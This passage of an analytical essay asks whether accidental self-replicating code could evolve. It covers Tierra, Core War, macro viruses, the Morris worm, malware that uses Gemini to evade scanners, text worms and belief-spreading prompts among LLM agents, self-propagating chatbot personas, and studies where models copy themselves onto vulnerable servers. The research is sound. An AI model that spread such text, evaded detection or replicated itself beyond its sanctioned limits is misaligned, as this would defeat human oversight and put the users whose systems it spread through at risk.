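Network Tierra is the closest anyone has deliberately come to Moravec's setting. Its programs reproduced, mutated and moved about on a network of working computers. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) describes tests on about 150 machines at seven institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe. The machines' owners had to install the software themselves. It ran in the background like a screen saver and paused for ten minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse.

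Processor time therefore varied from one machine to another and from hour to hour. A program that could find a fast, idle machine would have an advantage over one that stayed put. To ensure this, Ray added an "apocalypse", which killed every program on a machine at random intervals, so that only lineages that moved could survive.

The ancestor was much more elaborate than the one in the original Tierra. It ran on ten processors at once, which Ray compared to the cells of an animal. Two each copied half of the program. The other eight each collected data about a different machine, then compared the data to choose where to send the offspring. Ray counted two processors as different cell types if they ran different parts of the code, and he measured success by whether the number of types rose above two.

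Selection removes even an ingenious component if it uses resources and contributes nothing. In the early tests, the data-gathering part contained bugs, and selection usually removed it within a day, leaving only one part. *Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes a typical descendant that devoted 256 processors to copying, moved to machines at random, and used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes it copied.

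After Ray's team repaired the bugs, the sensory part persisted indefinitely. *Functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) reports that evolution several times duplicated a gene, meaning a section of code with its own function. The copying cells then used one version and the sensory cells the other, and the two versions gradually diverged. Biologists consider this process of duplication and divergence an important route to complexity in living things. Later analysis found that the sensory cells had divided their work between two groups, making three cell types in total.

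Ray had been looking for this result, but it is a small one. It shows that selection can preserve a complex program on a real network if the complexity helps it reproduce, and can add a little more complexity. It provides almost no evidence about whether such a program could arise there, because Ray's team had designed the two cell types, the data-gathering and the ability to move. Ray acknowledged that no evolving digital organism had contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that there was no evidence yet on whether digital evolution could approach organic evolution.

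Network Tierra also confined its organisms to the memory that the Tierra software set aside for them, and they could not touch the owner's files. Ray considered an escape "highly unlikely" because he thought ordinary machine code was probably too brittle to evolve, though he said nobody had tested this. The later experiments on randomly altered software make that reason look weaker than it did in 1995. Confinement is a better reason, because Tierran programs are written in a language that an ordinary computer's processor does not run, so the computer treats them as data.

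### Core War and changes made by a language model

Recent work has made it easier to evolve programs by no longer relying on random change. The 1984 game Core War puts programs called warriors into a shared memory of typically 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can copy itself to many places, search for its opponents, or scatter an instruction that stops any program that runs it. Ray wrote in 1992 that Core War programs could replicate but were unlikely to be able to evolve.

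*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors, the programs that fight in the game Core War. The model received a short manual for the game's language, wrote the first warriors, and then altered existing ones to try to improve them. The researchers' software ran the battles and kept the best warrior of each type, with types defined by how much memory a warrior covered and how many processes it started.

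Without selection, a warrior written by the model beat, on average, 1.7 percent of 294 warriors written by people. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of the 294. Together, the specialists beat or tied with 96.3 percent, but any one of them did so against only 27.9 percent, so selection against a single opponent produced programs that lost to most of the others.

In the next experiment, the opponents changed from round to round, because each new warrior had to do well against the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the winners became better against human-written warriors they had never met. One warrior from the project beat or tied with more than 84 percent of those human-written warriors. Across the experiment's 96 runs, which had different starting points, the winners' behaviour also became more alike, although their code did not.

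A growing set of opponents partly answers the levelling-off objection, because it kept up the pressure to improve, much as parasites did in Tierra. It also cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 percent compared with facing only the latest winner. But behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new opponent makes less difference as the list grows. The convergence between separate runs surprised them more. It suggests that Core War has one generally good way to play, which evolution approaches slowly, and that would make the game a poor place to look for endless novelty.

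Some warriors combined tactics, and one both copied itself and bombed its opponents. This resembles joining, except that the language model put the tactics together. The model supplied all of the variation, and did so efficiently because it had learned from the large amount of code people had already written. The researchers' software, rather than a warrior's ability to copy itself in the game, carried warriors into the next round. Earlier researchers had evolved warriors through random changes, although they mostly succeeded only in small memories, so Ray was too pessimistic about Core War even if we set language models aside.

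## Computer viruses that changed or merged by accident

Viruses and worms have been copying themselves on ordinary computers since the early 1980s, without a programming language designed to tolerate errors or a researcher to reward them. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) put the number of known viruses at several thousand, most of them for MS-DOS, the operating system of early IBM-compatible personal computers. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, a paper dating from 2008, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. As far as anyone knows, people wrote the ancestors of all of them, so they provide no evidence that self-replicating software can originate by accident. However, many changed by accident, and some combined by accident.

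### Viruses judged as living things

Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, checked computer viruses against a list of nine properties that researchers had associated with life.

| Property | Spafford's judgement |
|---|---|
| A pattern rather than a particular object | Near match |
| Reproduces itself | Apparently, but the computer does the copying |
| Stores a description of itself | Clear match |
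| Has a metabolism | No, the computer uses the same energy anyway |
| Interacts with its environment | Yes |
| Has parts that depend on one another | Yes, but it works again if someone takes it apart and reassembles it |
| Stays stable when its surroundings change | Yes, more so than most commercial software |
| Can evolve | No |
| Grows or expands | Yes, infected systems roughly doubled each year |

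Spafford's doubts about reproduction and metabolism matter little for the stray-code argument, which allows for host machinery, but his entry on evolution matters much more. Some viruses had over a dozen variants, which he attributed to programmers, calling them "the only source of change to computer viruses". However, he also mentioned that two strains of a Macintosh virus could interact to form infections unlike either parent, though the offspring were usually "sterile".

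Ray's shorter list contained only self-replication and open-ended evolution. He wrote that viruses and worms were capable of the first "but fortunately, not evolution", and thought they were unlikely ever to become fully living.

Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, took a more generous view of computer viruses. The Melissa virus of 1999 was reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks and clogged mail servers around the world. It was not a simulation, so it escapes the objection from critics of artificial life that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. Others object that computer viruses are mere parasites, because they need surroundings that will copy and run almost any code. Ackley replied that the inside of a living cell is equally hospitable to biological viruses.

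Ackley also proposed an explanation for why programs that copy themselves so well evolve so little. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into the program that runs. He compared the source code to genes and the finished program to a body. A virus copies the body directly, but substantial improvements to software normally require the source. In his view, source code does evolve and even recombines. He found the same text-matching package in his own networking software and twice in the image editor GIMP. But programmers had put it there, so his example shows that exchanging code is useful, not that it can happen without human help.

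### Viruses that survived damage

Spafford's claim that only programmers changed viruses soon stopped being true. From 1995, virus writers used the macro languages of Microsoft Word and Excel. A macro is a small program stored in a document or template to automate a task, so these viruses spread in the documents people sent one another.

Chess's *Mushy Mutating Macros* explains why macro viruses could survive errors that would have destroyed older viruses. The older viruses, written in machine code, were small and needed nearly every byte. Macro viruses contained comments, sections that seldom ran, and often several copies of the code that spread them. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* adds that Word detected damage in a macro only when it reached the damaged part, and that many virus writers had set their viruses to continue after an error.

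The errors came from the office software, which surprisingly often overwrote a few bytes or a whole macro with garbage during copying. Nearly all of the more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD arose this way. NPAD survived these errors because about half of its 100 lines were its payload, the part of a virus that does something other than spread, and this part rarely ran. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that Word's errors created thousands of macro-virus variants.

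These were inherited copying errors in a replicator in the wild, the raw material evolution needs. Most had no effect on how well the virus spread. For instance, each time the Gambler virus copied itself, Word inserted one more blank line into part of its code, so the number of added lines matched the number of generations but had no other effect.

Some accidental damage helped a virus by changing the code that anti-virus scanners used to recognise it. The best example is CIH, a machine-code virus for Windows, although successful accidents were rare in machine code. Corruption in a nonessential part of CIH hid it from most scanners but left it able to reproduce, so its copies could inherit the advantage. Iliopoulos and colleagues do not say how far the new form spread or how long it lasted.

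Other viruses lost parts. Because of a bug in the Rapi virus, an ordinary save copied only some of its macros to the new document. The reduced set still spread, soon lost more macros, and became stable with fewer than half of the original macros. Programs in Tierra also shrank, but they did so because shorter programs copied faster, whereas Bontchev reports no advantage for the smaller forms of Rapi.

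### Viruses that took each other's parts

Macro viruses also exchanged code, which anti-virus researchers called "snatching". Many of these viruses copied their macros by name, so if another macro with the same name had replaced one of their own, they copied the replacement. Some variants of the Showoff virus contained a macro originally from the Rapi virus. Bontchev describes two viruses "mating" on one machine to produce a new self-replicating set of macros, which usually behaved very differently from either original.

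Word macro viruses could exchange parts because the parts were whole macros with standard names. Word ran a macro called AutoOpen whenever somebody opened the document, whichever virus the macro came from. The programs ABCD and WXYZ had no such standard parts, so half of one was of little use to the other.

The most successful virus that picked up foreign macros was CAP. A 14-year-old boy in Venezuela wrote it, and it spread around the world within weeks. He had tried to prevent it from picking up foreign macros, but his precaution failed because of a quirk in Word. CAP normally had 10 or 15 macros, but one did almost all the work and needed only one other, so the rest could be damaged, replaced or missing. Bontchev pointed out that CAP could in principle acquire a destructive macro from another virus and start deleting files on Friday the 13th, though he did not report a case of this.

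Cebu copied every macro in a document, apparently because its author assumed there would be no others. One customer who suspected an infection installed ScanProt, Microsoft's anti-virus tool, which was also a set of macros. Cebu then distributed the tool with every infected document. In later samples, anti-virus macros had overwritten two of Cebu's four original macros and a third was missing, but the resulting set still reproduced.

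Anti-virus programs could create new viruses. A virus called Dzt had two macros, each able to spread alone. Suppose a machine was infected with the older Concept virus and then with Dzt, and one of Dzt's macros replaced a Concept macro of the same name. An imprecise scanner that recognised only Concept would delete every macro with a Concept name, including the one from Dzt. The other Dzt macro would remain as a new, working virus.

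Macro viruses gained new behaviour from these accidental changes, and sometimes a better chance of escaping detection. There seems to be no documented case in which picking up a macro made a virus spread better and the new form then displaced the old one, so Chess used an invented example. A virus shows a silly message every March, which reveals the infection. In February, someone installs a harmless macro that replaces the one responsible for the message, and the strain without the message outlives the original. Chess called this a crude case of natural selection, but he expected people to keep writing the most important new viruses.

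It is hard to say how often these accidents happened because the answer depends on what counts as a new virus. Bontchev defined a macro virus as a set of macros that could keep replicating from document to document, so losing one macro was enough to make a different virus. Rapi lost macros twice but kept its payload both times, so by this rule one corruption in the payload could create three new viruses. For CAP, the rule produced so many viruses that Bontchev abandoned it and treated them all as one.

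The conditions that let macro viruses spread did not last either. Lagadec (2019), in *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence*, dates the era of macro viruses from 1995 to 2003. From Office 2000 onwards, Microsoft Office disabled macros by default unless they had a digital signature, a code that ties a file to its publisher and becomes invalid if the file changes. Malicious macros returned around 2014, mainly in phishing e-mails as a first step in delivering other malware, and they no longer relied on copying themselves between documents to spread.

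### Worms that carried viruses

The macro viruses exchanged parts, but in January 2012 the security company Bitdefender reported that a virus and a worm had joined to form one file. A virus that infects program files can infect a worm on the same computer just as it can infect a word processor. The worm then carries the virus to the next machine.

Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, describes how the virus Virtob infected the worm Rimecud. Rimecud spread through file-sharing programs, USB drives and instant messages, and stole passwords. Virtob attached itself to program files and opened the computer to commands from its operators. The combined file did all of this, and its two sets of operators had probably never heard of each other. Virtob gained the worm's ways of travelling between computers. Some viruses of this type cannot travel between computers without help, so a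 worm would give them an ability that directly affects reproduction.

Bitdefender's press release *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) reports 40,000 such hybrids among 10 million infected files, or 0.4 percent. The company applied that rate to an estimated 65 million malware samples worldwide to get 260,000 hybrids. Both figures count files, so they don't show how many separate mergers took place. One hybrid that spread well could account for thousands of files.

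The news report *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) noted that Bitdefender had no evidence that the hybrids did more damage than the same virus and worm would do separately on one computer, but described it as plausible that the virus would spread more easily. This is a fair assessment of a claim from a company that sells anti-virus software, and it fits an earlier case. Iliopoulos and colleagues had seen worms carrying a virus called Pinfi, and found that scanners did not always recognise an infected worm, which helped both to survive.

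The hybrids are the closest parallel in the wild to the merger that produced mitochondria, since both partners could already reproduce and now spread together. But only the pairing was accidental, because the virus's author designed it to attach itself to program files. Nobody reported that the partners had adapted to each other or lost parts they no longer needed. The figures also come from a single sample in early January 2012, so it's unclear whether any particular hybrid lasted.

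### A worm with the wrong number in it

Design errors can be much more dramatic than copying errors. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that he meant to spread widely without attracting attention, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeal decision that upheld his conviction.

Morris knew that many copies on one machine would slow it down and expose the worm, so he programmed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy and to leave if it did. But an administrator could have protected a computer by making it always report a copy. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

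The one-in-seven ratio might have been harmless if the worm had rarely checked whether a machine was already infected. At 70 checks a day, an infected machine would gain ten more copies daily. Morris expected a shutdown to clear them only every week or two, so the machine could be running 70 or more by then. He badly underestimated how often the checks would happen, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message with instructions for stopping the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

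Morris's mistake made the worm cause a breakdown instead of a nuisance, but the worm would have replicated with any ratio. In the ARPANET collapse of 1980, by contrast, errors created the pattern that the network kept copying. Every copy of the worm also had the same faulty ratio, so there was no variation in it for selection to act on. The mistake probably shortened the worm's life by making it impossible to ignore. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) records that computer staff removed the worm from most machines within 48 to 72 hours.

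### Why no evolving lineage is known

Nobody has documented a computer virus in the wild whose descendants kept improving through natural selection. The history of macro viruses helps in judging the several explanations for this.

Virus authors generally want their programs to do a particular job, and the variation they add is mostly disguise. A polymorphic virus changes its appearance with every copy but not its behavior, and its author has decided in advance how it may vary. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a magazine article about virus writers, described the apparent evolution of viruses as an arms race between two groups of people, one creating new disguises and the other improving scanners to detect them. The article also described an exception, the physicist Mark Ludwig, who deliberately built viruses that could inherit whichever disguises had escaped detection. They did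 well against existing scanners in Ludwig's own tests, though the variation they inherited was still only in their disguise.

Exact copying and brittle code seem to explain more. Machine-code viruses had years to evolve, and the Jerusalem virus was still among the most commonly reported after about seven. Yet Chess says that these viruses hardly ever changed by accident, and that the changes almost always broke them. Macro viruses were written in a more tolerant language and copied unreliably, and thousands of working variants appeared. This is good evidence that a shortage of usable variation had limited the evolution of the older viruses.

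Iliopoulos and colleagues suggest that evolution works best when 10 to 40 percent of changes are harmless, and believe ordinary machine code falls far below that range. But Schulte's figure for harmless changes in executable files was 15.8 percent, so ordinary programs may be within it. Viruses probably tolerate fewer changes because their writers packed the code tightly.

Memory protection is a weaker explanation for why early viruses didn't evolve. Spafford notes that the common personal computers of his time had no hardware protection, and viruses spread widely on them without evolving. Protection also does little to stop an established virus, which spreads through files.

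Integrity checking and code signing act more directly against variation. An integrity checker records a checksum for each file and raises an alarm if the file later changes, whether the cause is a known virus, an unknown one or a faulty disk. A digital signature likewise reveals changes to software from an identified publisher. Either method can stop an altered copy, even one that works perfectly. Macro viruses declined after Office began to require signatures, which is consistent with this, though scanners were also improving at the time.

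Defenders cut lineages short by removing them, as the Morris worm shows. This can't be the whole explanation, because viruses such as Jerusalem survived for years. Removal should also select for variants that scanners miss, an advantage the accidental form of CIH had. Further evolution required more useful accidents, which were very rare in machine code.

### Would anyone recognise an accidental replicator?

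The absence of known cases would be weaker evidence if nobody could recognise one. Spafford cites proofs by Fred Cohen, Leonard Adleman and others that no program can identify every virus without ever making a mistake. A program that flagged every file would catch every virus, but it would also flag every harmless file.

The practical problem is more serious for this question, because scanners look for viruses that somebody has already analysed. They may recognise a damaged NPAD because much of NPAD is still there, but code that had assembled itself would have no known relative to match. Even damaged copies of familiar viruses caused confusion. According to an article in Virus Bulletin (1999), Office files usually stored each macro twice, once as text and once in a translated form that the computer ran. If corruption destroyed the text, the translated form could still work, so scanners that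 examined different forms gave different answers about the same file.

Researchers also discarded evidence of variation for good practical reasons. Bontchev recommended that scanners ignore blank lines and spacing in the newer macro language, because the office software kept changing them. Three variants of the Wazzu virus could become identical when an early test version of Word 97 translated them. Researchers' catalogues of viruses were therefore useful for disinfecting computers, but they are a poor record of how the viruses changed. Nobody seems to have followed a population of accidental variants to measure which left more copies.

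An accidental replicator that spread quietly and did little could therefore have escaped notice, or an analyst could have attributed it to an unknown author. One that spread widely is much less likely to have been missed, because it would have used up memory, filled disks or slowed networks, and people would have taken it apart, as they did with the Morris worm within days. The known accidents also show that specialists notice odd variants when they meet them. The record is good evidence against large, long-lived lineages of accidental origin, but weak evidence against small ones.

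### The forecast of evolving malware

Iliopoulos and colleagues accepted that self-evolving malware had not appeared by 2008, apart from a hint and some failed attempts. But they argued that someone could build it, and that complex new behaviour should be expected if they did. They predicted that scanners looking for suspicious behaviour would then quickly become ineffective.

The paper's main argument was about speed. Bacteria in a famous laboratory experiment took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and the paper estimates that computer viruses could go through that many in weeks. To do it in three weeks, a virus would need a new generation roughly every minute. A fast worm might manage that for a while, but a virus that spreads only when somebody opens a document would not. Speed also helps little unless enough variants work, as the machine-code viruses showed.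 The paper concedes that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, and that evolving malware might keep common features that defenders could use to recognise it.

Language models have since offered a new source of variation. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that anti-virus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's computer or network.

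PROMPTFLUX supports part of the forecast, because a model's changes are far more likely than random damage to leave a program working. But the variation is designed, since a person wrote the request and chose its purpose, and the model supplied the changes, as in the Core War experiments. The purpose was disguise, as it had been for polymorphic viruses since the early 1990s. Such a program would still need heredity and selection to evolve, and it would depend on a model that someone else runs and can withhold.

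## Self-copying text among language models

PROMPTFLUX, the malware that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, still needed an ordinary processor to run the result. A language model, a program trained to continue text, can do some of the processor's work. In a language-model agent, the model processes text, selects actions and carries them out through tools such as e-mail or file storage, so a sentence in plain English can be enough to make a computer copy something.

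This might remove an obstacle to Moravec's scenario. A processor rejects or crashes on most damaged code, whereas a model can often act on a message that has lost some words or been mixed with another. Stray text among models could therefore change in many ways and still spread. For selection to work on this text, the copies must also preserve enough of the original, including any useful changes.

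### Following damaged text

Models interpret damaged text fairly well. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested several models on sentences with thoroughly scrambled letters. GPT-4 reduced the number of small corrections needed to restore the original sentences by 95 percent.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tested five models on questions damaged in four ways. The models often still answered correctly, but their accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, and mixing in irrelevant sentences did the least. This suggests that models might still be able to interpret stray text, which would usually arrive surrounded by other text. However, the test was easier than recovering from accidental damage would be, because the researchers left the answer choices intact.

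Garg and Beck also trained two small models only on undamaged number sequences. These models could often continue a damaged sequence correctly, so the tolerance for damage doesn't seem to depend on seeing errors in training.

Answering a question is easier than replicating, though. A self-copying text has to keep whatever part leads the model to pass it on. If damage removes that part, a model can understand the rest and still not copy it.

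### What survives repeated copying

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly but lost their place in repetitive ones. Given 300 identical characters to copy, the model Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 and another time 224. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) used a less extreme test, in which a pattern of four to ten letters was repeated up to a length of 1,000, with a few letters changed at random. Such strings are difficult to copy because a model seems to find its place by looking for similar text nearby, and these strings contain many similar passages.

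*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points to training as another cause. Training rewards a model for predicting well on average, which doesn't guarantee a perfect long copy, and later training to be helpful can encourage it to summarise. When models edit a document repeatedly, the kind of error also depends on the model. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the damage by two weaker models but 22 to 27 percent of the damage by two stronger ones, which mostly distorted the content.

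Text changes faster when the task is to reword it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 round trips through Thai, the number was almost all that remained of the story, which now described an explosion and a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock. The same model lost facts from news stories four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions reduced the distortion.

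These changes are not entirely random. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps in which each model's output became the next one's input. The models had to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. For properties such as length and toxicity, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = a + s × starting value

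If s is 1, the differences between the starting texts last through the whole chain, and if s is 0, every chain ends at the same value, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The pull towards the attractor was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

Biologists estimate heredity in much the same way, from the slope of a line relating offspring to parents, so a strong attractor means weak heredity. Differences between two texts also shrink with each copy. If each copy kept 90 percent of the difference, only about half a percent would be left after 50 copies. Selection would have to favour the better text within the first few copies, before the difference disappeared.

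A model's ability to understand damaged text can therefore hinder evolution. When a model recognises a changed word as a mistake and restores the original, it removes a variation that a less capable copyist would have passed on. Models make damage fatal less often, as the hypothesis requires, but unless they copy word for word, they also make useful changes less likely to last.

### Text that people designed to spread

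Researchers have built self-copying text on purpose since at least 2024, when Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a worm made of text. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the worm spread between applications that look up stored text and give it to a language model. Such systems store the text word for word, so heredity is excellent, but ordinary software does much of the copying.

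In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that spreads by persuasion. Six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and instructions to promote it. Two of the beliefs were mostly harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and two were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. They counted another agent as infected only if the notes it saved for later clearly advocated the belief.

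The harmless beliefs spread more easily than the harmful ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on three of the tested models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but three others, including GPT-5.4, were immune. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions almost completely prevented infection.

In the most informative test, the first agent could contact only one other, which could then contact the rest. A replicator has to spread beyond the second agent, because a text that only its source passes on is just a broadcast. In most trials the beliefs did not spread that far, but in some they did. The researchers had bred these texts in an easier layout, where the first agent could reach everyone directly, which may explain part of the failure. Other texts did travel along chains of agents that met briefly and lost their working memory between meetings, by causing each agent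 to save them in its files.

Heredity in these experiments was partial. An infected agent usually passed on the theme in its own words, so the text varied widely, but there was little sign that later agents inherited particular changes. Most of the selection happened beforehand, when another language model repeatedly rewrote a pool of candidate texts and the researchers scored each one by how well it spread. This process resembles the breeding of Core War programs more than natural selection.

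The breeding gave texts about quite different beliefs the same vocabulary of consciousness, persistence, resonance and echoes, though nobody had asked for it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "viral persona". They found that texts could spread without it, and suggest that models may associate these themes with the spread of ideas.

### Chatbot personas and the people who posted them

The best candidate for text that came to spread without anyone designing it to appeared in 2025. Adele Lopez described it that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after searching by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts.

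Typically, a user reported that a chatbot, usually ChatGPT 4o, had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name and interests. The user then began posting the persona's long statements about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Many users also shared "seeds", short texts intended to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer records that could allow a particular persona to continue elsewhere. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a sudden increase at the start of April and a decline in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew ChatGPT 4o.

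Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. At that rate, even if everyone for whom a seed works reposts it, each poster must get more than two others to try it, on average, for the number of posters to grow. Lopez did not measure how many people tried or reposted a seed. The survey also didn't count users who saw the same texts and ignored them, so it can't show how fast anything spread.

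Lopez writes that people and their chatbots explicitly designed and tested the seeds. But nobody seems to have planned the wider pattern, in which similar personas led many unconnected users to produce and share such texts.

Critics have questioned how much the texts themselves caused their own spread. One commenter on Lopez's article argued that people posted them because they believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble. The commenter wrote that calling this infection is like describing Christianity as a text that replicates through human hosts, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Another commenter defended the comparison to infection, arguing that texts claiming to be conscious will spread better whether or not the claim is true. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also encouraged an inflated sense of importance.

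The seeds can count as replicators even though they depend on human belief, since chain letters depend on it too. But this dependence makes them weaker evidence for the hypothesis about models. People chose which texts to post, where to post them and which seeds to keep, so much of the copying and selection would have worked the same way for a chain letter.

A more serious problem is that similar personas need not have a common ancestor. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find their own supposed discoveries in other people's posts, and took this as evidence that the themes had arisen independently. If so, the model produced the resemblance and no copying was necessary, just as chains with different starting texts can end at the same attractor. The "viral persona" in the later experiments fits this explanation, because it too appeared in texts on unrelated subjects. It could also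 be a distant descendant of the 2025 posts, if these entered the training data of later models, as many of the users' statements were meant to do.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and the persona is only a symptom of it. A friendly persona could then belong to a pattern that spreads in ways that harm its users. As a test, the essay proposes that if selection is strong, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, some suited to long private conversations and others to rapid public posting. A lack of distinct strains would count against strong selection, although generations lasting days or weeks would leave time for only a limited number of copies. Nobody seems to have repeated Lopez's survey to check for such strains.

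The personas show some heredity, through seeds and spores, and they vary a great deal. Selection among them is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

### Agents that post to one another

Networks of agents could in principle copy text without human involvement. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened to language-model agents in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that the agents "may operate autonomously", and the bibliography of *Form Without Function* (2026) includes a security report that calls Moltbook a social network "Any Human Can Control". A text that spread there may therefore have had human help.

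Moltbook had some of the conditions a replicator needs. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises research which found that almost all active agents became connected within a day, but that they mainly broadcast and replied to each other much less than people do on similar sites. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found substantial duplication of text.

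Duplicates are weak evidence of replication, however. Two agents may post the same text because they run on the same model or their owners gave them the same instructions. To show that one agent's post caused the other's, researchers would have to trace individual texts from agent to agent.

A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of posts on the site received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. Upvoting a post does not copy it, so this inequality would matter for evolution only if popular posts led other agents to write similar ones, and if those inherited whatever had made the originals popular.

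Experiments can separate the effects of selection from the models' own tendencies more cleanly. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving for ten generations. The better-scoring half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model might have drifted towards cooperative strategies regardless of which agents survived. The market study therefore included a neutral condition, without selection, to measure that drift. An equivalent control for the personas of 2025 would be many long conversations between the same chatbot and people who had never seen a seed.

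Agents can also select text before anyone else reads it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models agents that read a shared body of text and add to it. Ordinary agents imitate what they have read, while "lookahead" agents favour words that are likely to lead to an acceptable result. Lookahead agents change the shared text in a consistent direction, but the criterion for acceptance may be unrelated to whether text gets copied.

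### Models that copy their own software

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. On 11 of its tasks, the best model's success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute also reported that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. Air and colleagues then instructed models to carry out the whole process against deliberately vulnerable servers. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another model in 81 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for a version released nine months earlier. A smaller model copied itself through a chain of three further machines in under three hours.

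These models replicate much more completely than any seed text, but selection cannot act on identical copies. Air and colleagues' agents installed their copies in different ways, but the model, which mainly determined how well the next attempt would go, stayed the same.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for a way around this using a 1,791-byte text that served as both a program and training material. When run, the program trained a small new language model to write out the same text, which could then train the next model. Although the copying errors were accidental, the first text was not, since another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had written it.

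Hintze took 20 copies in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact. That is roughly one error per 5,000 bytes. All the altered copies failed, because nearly any change broke the program. He then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one copy, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that copy's offspring inherited the change, which had no more effect than the blank lines in the Gambler virus.

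This result narrows the hypothesis considerably. A language model copied the text, but the text was still as brittle as ordinary code because an ordinary interpreter had to run it. The tolerance comes from a model reading the text and acting on it, so it would not help stray machine code that a model merely passed on.

In further experiments, selection improved Hintze's replicators but also favoured more accurate copying. A language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its copying errors to zero. When Hintze let small models copy and alter the numbers that store what they have learned, the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled. Training each offspring of a larger model on its parent's output would provide variation, but each generation took days of computing even for one of the smallest ordinary models.

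### Whether mixing added anything

Text is much easier to combine than machine code, because a model that receives two messages can write a third that draws on both. *Evolutionary ecology of words* (2025) describes "language model crossover", a method researchers already use, in which a model writes offspring based on several parent texts. It has worked for sentences, equations and Python code. The model fixes the point where the parts meet, which is where the swapped halves of ABCD and WXYZ would have failed. But people set up the procedure and decide which offspring to keep.

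Mixing also happens without such a procedure. In the whale experiment, one agent was writing a simple cipher program when it received a message about whales. In its reply, the agent treated the cipher, which leaves some characters unchanged, as a lesson in preservation. The belief now included material from its new host's work, which may have made it easier to adopt, though Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test this.

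*Persona Parasitology* suggests that free mixing probably would not help the personas of 2025 very much, because a strong individual identity seems to be part of what makes them spread. The "viral persona" can also be explained without mixing, since the same vocabulary appeared in texts that the researchers had bred separately. No one seems to have reported texts among language models that could keep spreading only together, like the updates in the ARPANET ring.

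## Whether reproducing code would become intelligent

Text that spreads among language models relies on intelligence the models already have. The last premise of the stray-code argument requires more, because selection among replicators would have to produce intelligence where there was none. Intelligence here means the ability to solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems, whether or not the solver has experiences.

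### Predictions of unplanned intelligence

In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) argued from the history of animals that intelligence "seems to follow from mobility". An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can kill it, so selection favours a better brain. Octopuses, birds and whales evolved intelligence independently, while plants, sponges and clams, which stay in one place, never evolved it.

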